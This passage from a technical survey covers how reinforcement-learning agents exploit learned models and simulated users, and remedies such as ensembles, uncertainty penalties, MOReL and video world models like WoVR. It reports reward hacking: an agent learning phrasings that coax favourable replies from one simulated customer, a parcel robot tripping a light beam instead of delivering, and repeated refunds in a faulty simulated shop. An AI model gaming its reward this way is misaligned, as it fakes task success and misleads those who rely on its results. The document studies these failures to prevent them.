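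The participants also judged whether the agent had done the task. They considered 33 percent of the rewarded conversations failed or only partly successful, and 70.6 percent of the unrewarded ones successful. These shares imply that participants considered about 68 percent of all conversations successful, close to the 64 percent that were rewarded, even though their judgments disagreed with the reward on nearly half of the conversations. Later audits found faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark, and these may explain some of the disagreement.

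That agent had not trained against the simulated customers, so exploitation did not cause its model gap. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *LOGIGEN* what can happen when an agent does train against a simulated customer. Their agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to change a database according to a customer's wishes and a set of company rules. The reward came from comparing the database row by row with the correct final version, which left little room for a reward hack that depends on sounding convincing.

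DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer during training, at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. A low temperature makes the simulator more predictable, as in the Doom experiment. The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, which would normally look like better learning.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents at many points in training on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, with two different models as the customer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer again, the low-temperature agent kept its high scores throughout. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 stayed stable or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

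Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. The database check was the same for both test customers, so the falling score points to the simulated user rather than the reward, which makes this model exploitation in the terms used here. Replaying in a second model is a limited check, because GPT-4.1 isn't a person and may share habits with DeepSeek-V3.2 that the high-temperature agent still exploits. The paper's main result, a 79.5 percent success rate on τ²-bench, can't be used to detect the problem because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing.

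Suh and colleagues then ran a test with people. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, and the same two language models judged every conversation. One simulated user was a model instructed to role-play a person. Another was the same model after training on real users' messages to chatbots. The scores in the first two rows are out of 100, and the last row shows how often people preferred the trained assistant to the original.

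| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with imitator of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| A second imitator, trained on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (283 participants) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points with its training partner and 12 with the unfamiliar simulator, but showed no measurable gain with people, given a margin of error of about 4 points. Testing with a second simulator therefore revealed part of the problem but still overestimated the gain with people. In a related comparison, an assistant trained with a role-player fell further behind as conversations with the imitator got longer, much as errors compound in a long rollout.

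Bad judging could also be the cause, because the judges never scored the conversations with people, which is the second of the three measurements. However, the assistant trained with the imitator had the same judges and did improve with people, so bad judging alone can't explain why the other assistant didn't.

Testing with more simulators gives stronger evidence. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with its specialised user simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar user models. But as Zhou and colleagues write, agreement among simulators "cannot replace a human check" when the claim is about real users.

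### Simulated software

A language model can also simulate the software that an agent operates. The agent sends a command, such as a request to book a room, and the model writes the reply that the booking system would give. Developers then don't have to build the system, but the model must also keep track of what the command changed.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this. They ran 400 commands from 167 small programs to get the correct results. For each command, they gave seven leading models the program's current data, the command and the code that carries it out. The models had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. The table shows the results for GLM-5, which had the most accurate replies overall, and the range for all seven models.

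| Changes to the stored data | GLM-5: correct replies | GLM-5: correct data | All seven: correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 94% | 44% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 81.5% | 14% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 70% | 28% | 4–28% |

Accuracy partly recovers in the last row because some large changes are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

The models often reply correctly even when they get the data wrong. For commands that should have made at least three changes, four of the models gave a correct reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they made a data error. Neither the agent nor a person reading the conversation would notice the error. For example, if a simulated shop confirms a refund but never records it, an agent rewarded for customer satisfaction could refund the same order repeatedly. A real shop would refuse the repeat refunds.

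The test is strict, and not every mismatch matters. Between 23 and 28 percent of the data errors on these larger changes involved values such as the exact time of the command, which no model could have predicted. But the models were given the full data and the code. A simulator that has to work out the current state from the conversation so far has a harder task. Liu and colleagues also used recorded commands, not ones an agent had chosen because they scored well.

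Their examples also show why checking one model against another can fail. The real program accepted three wildlife sightings added by one command, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all rejected them for the same invented reason, that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. In another case, four models filled in the same wrong status for a piece of returned equipment. The status was sensible but didn't appear in the code. Models trained on similar text can make the same wrong prediction when a program doesn't work the way similar software usually does.

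Developers who have records of the real software can check the simulator against those instead. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reconstructs the state before each recorded command and runs the command on the simulated tool from that state. Tools from a baseline method scored only 53.3 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. This was largely because they invented rules and rejected valid commands for breaking them. The check needs no new real trials, but it covers only recorded commands, and an agent in training may find others.

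The cause of a false success is hardest to identify when one language model supplies both the environment and the reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulated user who agrees with the agent's mistakes can teach it to seek approval instead of completing the task. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini simulates the office software and then decides whether the agent succeeded. If it mistakenly treats a meeting as scheduled, it may write a false confirmation and then reward the agent for it. To separate model errors from reward errors, developers can run the agent in the real software, have o4-mini score the transcripts, and compare its verdicts with the software's final state.

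Li and colleagues report only the agent's final success in the real software, where simulated training did well. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, the agent trained in the simulator completed 64.7 percent of two-application tasks and 34.5 percent of three-application tasks, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 percent for an agent trained in the real software. The simulator gave more informative error messages, such as one about a meeting overlapping with a lunch break, which may have helped the agent learn. The scores move in steps of about 2 points, which suggests around 50 tasks of each kind, so the lead is only a few tasks. Still, a simulator full of errors can be useful for training if the agent doesn't come to depend on them.

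### When a real trial is too costly

Carrying out the plan for real is the decisive test, but it can be expensive or dangerous. Suh and colleagues call their measure expensive because it requires a study with people. A robot can break itself or injure someone, and an agent can't take back a payment or an email it has sent.

Developers can make real-world checks easier or safer in several ways. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Software agents can often work on a copy of the real system with test accounts, where mistakes are reversible. A robot can carry out the first few steps of a plan slowly while a program compares each predicted state with the observed one. This comparison would stop the parcel robot at the wall but not the sensor trick, because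 every prediction in that plan is correct.

When several policies each get only a few real runs, the best policy's score overstates its true success rate, just as the best simulated plan's score overstates how well that plan will work. The chosen policy needs fresh runs to get a reliable score.

In some plans, the only doubtful step can't be undone. An engineer can test everything that leads up to it, but has to judge that step from models and recordings, which may all share the same error.

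## Restraining the planner and correcting the model

When a planner exploits its model, an engineer can restrain the planner or correct the model. A restraint steers the planner away from predictions based on too little data, and it needs no new trials. A correction gives the model new information about where it is wrong. Many restraints come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so no real trial will expose a model error before the policy is finished.

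### Several models instead of one

A plan that exploits one network's error may fail in another network trained on the same data. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, use this in a method called ME-TRPO:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment, usually for 3,000 steps, and add the results to the data.
2. Train every network in the ensemble on all the data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
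3. Improve the policy on simulated rollouts, picking a network at random to predict each step.
4. After every five updates, check in how many of the networks the policy still improves. Once the share stays below 70 percent, return to step 1.

With a single network and a simulated swimming robot, the predicted return rose during step 3 while the real return fell. Results kept improving as the ensemble grew to 20 networks. ME-TRPO matched the best methods that learn without a model, using about a hundredth of the real data. But its runs were long, from about 10 hours for the swimmer to 110 hours for a four-legged robot on one graphics processor, with most of that time spent training the networks.

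How the networks are combined also matters. When Kurutach and colleagues replaced the random choice in step 3 with the mean or median of the networks' predictions, the policy could still exploit the model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) use an ensemble to plan at decision time. Their method, PETS, starts many simulated copies of the current state for each candidate sequence of actions. Each copy draws its next state from a network's predicted distribution and repeats this until the sequence ends (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer real samples than one standard model-free method and 125 times fewer than another.

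Averaging helps only against errors that the networks don't share. If each network's error about a plan has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$, the average over $K$ networks has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

Suppose each network's prediction error has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the expected overstatement of the highest-scoring of a thousand equally good plans from $3.2\sigma$ to $1.4\sigma$. Averaging helps less when the networks' errors are correlated. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation of the error from $\sigma$ to only $0.77\sigma$, and averaging a hundred reduces it to $0.71\sigma$.

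### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO, a 2019 method by Janner and colleagues, limits how far errors can compound by starting each simulated rollout at a recorded real state and running it for only $k$ steps. The policy trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps (summarised in *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). In the earlier example of a 1-centimetre error that grows by a fifth with each step, the worst case is 7 centimetres after 5 steps and 1.87 metres after 20.

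A value function estimates all the reward beyond step $k$, so the agent can still pursue distant goals. For the same reason, short rollouts don't stop an exploit that takes a single step. If the recordings include states beside the parcel robot's wall, one false prediction is enough to take the robot through the wall, and the value function then passes the false reward back to earlier states.

Short rollouts also introduce an error. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing a learned model with the exact simulator and changing nothing else. They tested MOBILE, a leading method that uses short rollouts and penalizes uncertain predictions. The exact simulator left no uncertainty, so the penalty vanished.

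| Task | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The failure comes from states that a rollout can reach only on its last step. Training uses the estimated values of these states to estimate the values of earlier ones, but the agent never acts from them, so nothing corrects the errors. The policy then steers toward whichever of these states has the most overestimated value. In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues fixed this by supplying the true values for 0.4 percent of states. For realistic tasks, they propose RAVL, which trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate.

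The model gap is zero in an exact simulator, so this failure is the estimation error from the second section, which also arises when a search stops early. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for model uncertainty had mostly been suppressing this error by accident, because the last states of a rollout also tend to be the uncertain ones. They add that models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere.

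Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, lengthen the rollouts instead. Their method, NEUBAY, continues a rollout until ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings, which often takes 64 to 512 steps. When they lowered that threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the agent again relied too much on inflated values. Long rollouts also need a good ensemble. The average score fell to 65.9 when NEUBAY used five networks instead of its usual 100.

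### Charging for uncertainty

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, builds on MBPO and subtracts a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the price. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, then for every policy

$$J(\pi;\hat M,\hat R-\lambda u) \;\le\; J(\pi;M^*,\hat R)$$

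The penalised score therefore never exceeds the proxy return in the real environment. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy's return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's penalty. Since the model should be accurate about the recorded behaviour, the agent should do about as well as that behaviour or better.

The guarantee requires a large penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ must be 99, so misplacing 1 percent of the probability reduces the reward by 0.99 points, almost the largest possible reward for a step. The true error is also unknown. Yu and colleagues estimate it with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, concede that this has no guarantee, and tune $\lambda$ by hand. Their estimate is also high for random events, even if the model has the odds right. *Deep Reinforcement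 Learning* describes the penalty in such methods as ensemble disagreement, which is meant to measure only what the model doesn't know.

The parcel robot example, ignoring the sensor trick for now, shows what a penalty can do. Here $u$ is ensemble disagreement, $\lambda = 0.5$, and penalties are discounted like rewards. On ordinary steps, $u = 0.02$. The plan through the wall crosses it on the second step, where some networks predict a passage and others a collision, so $u = 0.8$. In the last column, every network has learned the same mistake, so $u$ is 0.02 on that step too.

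| Plan | Predicted return | Penalised, networks disagree about the wall | Penalised, networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wall | 0.729 | 0.389 | 0.705 |
| Honest route | 0.478 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

When the networks disagree, the honest route outscores the wall plan for any $\lambda$ above 0.43. Above about 5.1, the honest route scores below zero, and a robot whose model is certain about the result of standing still will stand still. When the networks make the same mistake, no value of $\lambda$ helps. Raising it lowers the honest route's score more than the wall plan's, because the honest route has more steps.

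In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the score on 11 of 12 datasets. It helped most when the recordings showed a different task from the one the agent had to learn. In one test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to learn to make it run at an angle of 30 degrees. The agent scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best recorded run scored 2,312. The penalty lowered the score on one dataset, for a hopping robot, from 56 to 24. An agent that only imitated the recordings scored 112 on that dataset.

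Recent work still uses such penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots. But the best penalty strength varies across datasets. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, a weak one left the average score almost unchanged and the strongest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4, yet on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. They chose NEUBAY's other settings by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, but an agent that has only recordings can't do it.

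*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also warns that penalties based on inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make policies worse. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies with different degrees of pessimism and chooses among them state by state once real trials begin.

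### Ending the rollout

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a sharp line instead of charging a price. They measure the largest difference between any two networks' predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent enters a state called HALT, where it stays permanently and loses $\kappa$ points at every step. The parcel robot's planner would drop its plan to go through the wall if the networks disagreed about what happens there, but would keep the plan if they all predicted a passage.

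If the model misplaces at most a share $\alpha$ of the probability in the known region, and the starting states are right, any policy's score in this altered model exceeds its real score by at most $2\gamma\alpha R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is still about 20 points out of a possible 100. In practice $\alpha$ is unknown, because the threshold applies to disagreement, not error.

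In experiments with four networks, an unguarded planner improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred updates on three of four simulated robots, while MOReL's real return rose almost steadily. MOReL's learning depended heavily on the recordings. The four-legged robot earned 3,663 points when the recordings came from a partly trained policy and 1,001 when they came from a random one.

Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which ending the rollout would prevent. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, penalizing moderately uncertain states and ending the rollout in very uncertain ones.

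### Planning against the worst plausible model

A planner can also judge each policy by the model in which it does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;J(\pi;M,\hat R)$$

The set $\mathcal M$ contains every model that fits the recordings reasonably well. If the true dynamics are in the set, the worst-case score cannot exceed the real proxy return. Domain randomisation instead averages over its simulators, so a large enough gain in a few can offset losses in the rest.

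The parcel robot's plan to go through the wall scores 0 if any plausible model has a solid wall. But if the recordings are so sparse that some plausible model also blocks the corridor, the corridor route scores 0 too, and moving scores no better than staying still. When the recordings themselves are wrong, like the mislabelled positions in the Wall navigation task, the set of plausible models may not include the true dynamics.

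Searching every plausible neural network is impossible, so RAMBO, a 2022 method by Rigter and colleagues, approximates the search with what Sims and colleagues describe as a two-player game between the policy and the model. The policy raises its predicted return, and training then adjusts the model to lower that return while still fitting the recordings. In adversarial world modelling, by contrast, the adversary disturbs the model's inputs. In the comparison by Ni and colleagues, RAMBO averages 68.9 on the 12 locomotion datasets and MOPO averages 70.3, so planning for the worst case has shown no clear advantage over a simple penalty on these tasks. NEUBAY, which has no deliberate pessimism, reaches 80.1, and the best pessimistic method reaches 83.6.

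### Trying the plan and retraining

An agent that can act in the real environment has a more direct remedy, which is to run its best plan, add the outcome to the data, retrain the model and plan again. ME-TRPO and MBPO both work this way, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single pass through MBPO's loop.

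This tends to remove exploits because the planner selects plans that rely on the errors that need correcting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parcel robot's model has the equivalent of three observed passages through the wall with no failures, and five successes in six attempts to trigger the light beam with the arm. Each real run adds one observation. The table shows the predicted return of each plan.

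| Real runs so far | Through the wall | Sensor trick | Honest route | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.492 | 0.478 | Wall, fails |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.492 | 0.478 | Wall, fails |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.492 | 0.478 | Trick, collects the reward |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.506 | 0.478 | Trick, collects the reward |
| 22 | 0.437 | 0.568 | 0.478 | Trick, collects the reward |

As in MuZero's training, more data correct the model error but not the reward hack, because the hack does earn the reward the model predicts. The model becomes more accurate in both cases, but after 22 runs the robot still hasn't delivered a parcel.

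Removing one exploit doesn't make the next plan sound, because the planner switches to whichever remaining plan the model overrates most. An improved policy also reaches states that earlier policies never visited, where there is again little data. And because a network uses the same weights for all its predictions, correcting one can make others worse. In a small environment with few states, the planner eventually runs out of errors to exploit. For a robot that relies on camera images, the errors don't run out, and a single round of retraining may help little, as Agrawal and colleagues found on two of their tasks.

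Real trials also don't correct the model when it underrates a good plan, because the planner never runs that plan and so no outcome contradicts the model. Pessimism makes this worse by keeping the agent away from everything it is unsure about.

### Seeking out uncertainty

R-Max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is optimistic instead of pessimistic. It assumes that any action the agent has not yet tried a set number of times in a state leads to the highest possible reward from then on. Kidambi and colleagues note that R-Max already divided the world into known and unknown regions, as MOReL does. MOReL, however, assumes very low reward in the unknown region.

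An R-Max agent deliberately exploits its model's overestimates of reward. It heads for the unknown region, where the model predicts high reward, and either finds that reward or collects data that correct the model. If the number of states and actions is limited, the agent can be misled only a limited number of times. This approach suits an agent that can fail without serious harm. An offline agent cannot collect new data, so it would choose an untested action and never learn that it was a mistake. A robot might damage itself by trying the action.

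Without such curiosity, an agent can miss a better option. In an example from Ni and colleagues, a player has 100 turns on two slot machines, and the recordings cover only one, which pays half the time. The networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the other machine. With a strong enough penalty for this disagreement, the agent plays the familiar machine on every turn, even if the other one always pays. NEUBAY instead uses the whole ensemble to train an agent with a memory, with neither a penalty nor a bonus. That agent tries the unknown machine briefly and then stays with the better one. It loses a little when the unknown machine is worse but gains a lot when it is much better.

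### Corrections from human judgement

People can often spot an impossible event without knowing how to do the task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using this ability to repair a model when real trials are too costly. In their method, RENEW, a person compares two simulated rollouts and picks the more realistic one. The model gives each rollout $\sigma$ a log-probability, and the difference between two of these predicts the person's answer:

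$$\ell_\theta(\sigma)=\sum_t \log \hat M_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\ell_\theta(\sigma)-\ell_\theta(\sigma')]}}$$

Training changes the weights $\theta$ to make the actual answers more probable. Methods that learn a reward from human preferences use the same formula with a reward in place of $\ell_\theta$.

Suppose the parcel robot's model gives 90 percent probability to passing through the wall and 10 percent to stopping in front of it. The model then predicts that a person comparing the two outcomes will choose passing through nine times out of ten. If the person says that stopping is more realistic, training moves probability from passing through to stopping. But if the person is asked which outcome is better for the task, they may choose passing through, as with the maze in the first section. Training would then raise its probability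 above 90 percent, and the planner would rate the plan through the wall even higher.

A single comparison carries little information. Models trained from scratch needed about a million labels to match the accuracy that other models reached with 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and asks mostly about states where the models in an ensemble disagree. On 10×10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the same number of labels went to randomly chosen states. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on random states left the model worse than before, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions risk overwriting correct predictions.

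A program that knew the true transitions supplied all of these labels without mistakes, so the figures are a best case. The environments were also small. The experiments measured the model's accuracy and disagreement, but did not test whether a planner then earned more reward in the real environment. RENEW also shares a weakness with uncertainty penalties. If every network predicts the passage through the wall, few of the questions will be about it.

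### What the remedies do to a reward hack

Suppose the recordings include a few occasions when the robot's arm broke the light beam, so that the model predicts the sensor trick correctly.

| Remedy | Effect on the sensor trick |
|---|---|
| Ensemble, or worst plausible model | None, since every model that fits the data predicts the reward |
| Short rollouts | None, since the value function passes the reward back |
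| Uncertainty penalty, or ending rollouts | Little or none, since the networks agree |
| Real trials | The trick pays, so the agent repeats it |
| Judgements of realism | None, since nothing impossible happens |
| Staying close to trusted behaviour | Rarer, if trusted behaviour seldom includes it |
| Changing the reward | Gone, if the new reward tells a delivery from an arm |

With the penalty from the earlier example, the trick scores 0.554 and the honest route 0.431. Raising $\lambda$ makes matters worse because the trick takes fewer steps. The honest route's score drops below zero when $\lambda$ is about 5.1, but the trick's score stays above zero until $\lambda$ is about 8.

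If the recordings contain nothing like the trick, the networks probably disagree about it, and a penalty discourages it along with everything else unfamiliar. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows how strong this protection can be. The researchers used standard offline methods to train policies on recordings whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. For a one-legged hopping robot, these policies often outperformed the policy that had made the recordings, and sometimes outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

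Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. They prove for several methods, including MOPO and MOReL, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent maximises its reward only among behaviours that stay within the recordings. Recordings of a hopping robot typically stop when it falls, so an agent that stays within them has to stay upright, whatever its reward. They also warn that the data can be biased against the behaviour the designer intends, and then even the right reward leads to the wrong behaviour.

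Collecting wider data therefore involves a tradeoff. It makes the model more accurate and allows a better policy if the reward is right, but Li and colleagues point out that it can also make the agent more sensitive to a wrong reward. If the parcel robot has seen only deliveries around the wall, a pessimistic planner delivers parcels despite the faulty beam. Adding recordings of the arm in the beam corrects the model, which lets the planner use the trick. Li and colleagues suggest training on deliberately wrong rewards as well as the true one. If a policy trained on the wrong rewards still does well, good performance is weak evidence that the reward is right.

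Staying close to trusted behaviour is a stronger restraint because it counts how often that behaviour takes an action, and not only whether the recordings include it. In its usual form, the agent maximises its return minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a trusted policy $\pi_0$. For a single choice between plans, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{J(a)/\beta}$$

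If the trusted policy uses the sensor trick once in a thousand runs, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the agent uses it in 0.3 percent of runs. At $\beta = 0.01$ the restraint is too weak, and the agent uses the trick in 99 percent of runs. A strong restraint also makes the agent less likely to choose any honest plan that is better than the trusted ones.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that restraining a model more strongly can increase reward hacking. They trained a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers at each of three strengths of restraint, then trained each version further against a learned proxy reward while tracking its accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the restraint, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence, because three results fall into that order by chance one time in six. The measure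 is also based on the proxy reward minus the true one, each relative to its starting level, and this difference was negative for most of training. By their own definition, a negative difference means that the proxy understates performance, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as overstating performance.

Changing the reward addresses the hack directly. If the robot gets its reward only when the beam registers an arrival and a scale in the floor registers the parcel's weight, the sensor trick earns nothing. With this reward, the penalty, and networks that disagree about the wall, the wall plan scores 0.389 and the honest route 0.431, so the planner delivers the parcel. Both changes are needed, because the planner would have chosen the sensor trick with the penalty alone and the wall plan with the new reward alone. The new reward may still be exploitable, for instance if the robot can press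 on the scale with one arm while it breaks the beam with the other.

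## Training robots inside learned video simulators

A video world model is a learned model that takes the last few camera frames and a robot's commanded movements and predicts the next frames. Several groups now train robot policies in such models, because practice on a real robot is slow, needs someone to reset the scene, and can break things. The policies are mostly vision-language-action models, networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output arm movements. The characteristic fault of video world models is false success, where the video shows the robot completing a task with movements that would fail in reality.

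### From recordings to a real arm

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe a system that does its reinforcement learning entirely in generated video. They used it to teach a Franka robot arm to put a banana on a plate, put bread in a toaster and open a drawer:

1. People steered the arm through each task 25 times, and a policy called OpenVLA-OFT learned to imitate them.
2. The researchers saved this policy at several points in its training, ran the saved versions on the arm, and recorded 120 runs per task.
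3. They trained Wan2.2, a general video generator, on the recordings to predict the next frames from the arm's movements.
4. The policy acted in the generated video. It received a frame, chose a short series of movements, received the frames that the generator produced in response, and went on for up to 160 steps.
5. A small image classifier looked at the new frames and gave a reward of 1 when it put the probability of success at 0.5 or more.
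6. Reinforcement learning made the movements in successful rollouts more likely, and the policy went back to step 4.
7. The researchers ran the finished policy on the arm and counted real successes.

False successes can arise at steps 3, 4 and 5. If the recordings contain few failures, the generator may learn that whenever a gripper closes near an object, the object rises with it. During a rollout, the generator predicts new frames from frames it has already generated, so its errors compound. The classifier may then label a frame as a success when it doesn't show one. The classifier's error is part of the reward gap if it also occurs with real footage, for instance if a banana held between the camera and the plate causes the same mistake on the real arm.

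Step 6 can then amplify the error. WoVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs several rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other. If rollout $m$ has outcome $y_m$, either 1 or 0, its weight in the update is its advantage

$$A_m = \frac{y_m - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's outcomes. Suppose eight rollouts would all fail on the real arm. If the simulator shows all eight failing, the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. If it shows one of them succeeding, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training pushes the policy towards a movement that doesn't work. With four false successes, each gets only 1.0, and with eight the advantages are zero again. A false success therefore gets the strongest push when it is rare.

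### Accurate arms and lost objects

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that compares generated video with what really happened. Its 335 recordings show robots or human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, with several attempts in each. In the recordings that people controlled, about 40 percent of the attempts fail. A video model receives the first frame and the recorded movements, and has to generate the rest of the video.

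The table gives scores out of 100 for a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2. The outcome score is the share of statements, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", that are true of the last generated frame of each attempt. The position score measures how closely the positions of the arm and the objects match their real positions.

| Video model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, whole recording |
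|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |

The outcome score is lowered by missed successes as well as false ones, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40 percent of attempts were false successes. But the models clearly track the arm more accurately than the objects it touches. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 for placing the arm correctly in all three camera views over whole recordings. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. In one of the benchmark's examples, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated gripper lifts it.

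A good match to the arm's path is also weak evidence that a model gets outcomes right. When a trained policy controlled the robot instead of a person, IRASim's position score was 27 points below GE-Sim's, yet its outcome score was slightly higher, at 62 against 57. (Each of those two has a margin of about 7 points, so they may really be equal.)

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for false success directly by changing successful movements so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or opening the hand too early. Predicting success anyway, which they call optimism bias, was pervasive across the 12 model configurations they tested. Neither larger models nor models with more realistic pictures were reliably better at following the commanded movements. Yang and colleagues think the bias comes from the training data. People mostly record robots to provide examples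 for imitation and keep the successful attempts, so a model can often predict the outcome from the first image and largely ignore the movements.

In GRPO, the policy would learn nothing from a model that showed success whatever the robot did. A model that overestimates the success of only some movements is dangerous, because the policy can learn to prefer those movements.

### What WoVR does about it

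WoVR tries to limit false success in three ways, the first of which is to keep the generated video stable. The generator always receives the first real frame along with its four most recent ones. Without the fixed first frame, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 36.7 to 73.9 over 512 frames, and objects drifted or disappeared. WoVR also adds a little noise to the recent frames during training, so that the generator learns to cope with its own imperfect output.

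WoVR also starts some rollouts near a critical moment instead of at the beginning. For each task, the researchers pick the step at which the original policy typically starts to fail and give the generator the four real frames before it. The decisive grasp then comes early in the rollout, before many errors have built up. MBPO, described in the previous section, also starts from recorded states, but WoVR's rollouts run until success or a time limit.

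Finally, after the policy has improved, the researchers refine the generator once by retraining it on new runs recorded with that policy. They then continue training the policy.

The experiments used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The "real" trajectories came from LIBERO's physics simulator, which stands in for the real world. The starting policy was trained on one demonstration per task, and every method could use 2,500 real trajectories in each of four groups of tasks. WoVR used 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains policies in generated video.

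| Success rate (%) | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO directly in LIBERO | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6 | 66.6 | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| Object | 36.4 | 45.2 | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 77.4 |
| Long | 13.8 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| Average | 40.5 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 69.5 |

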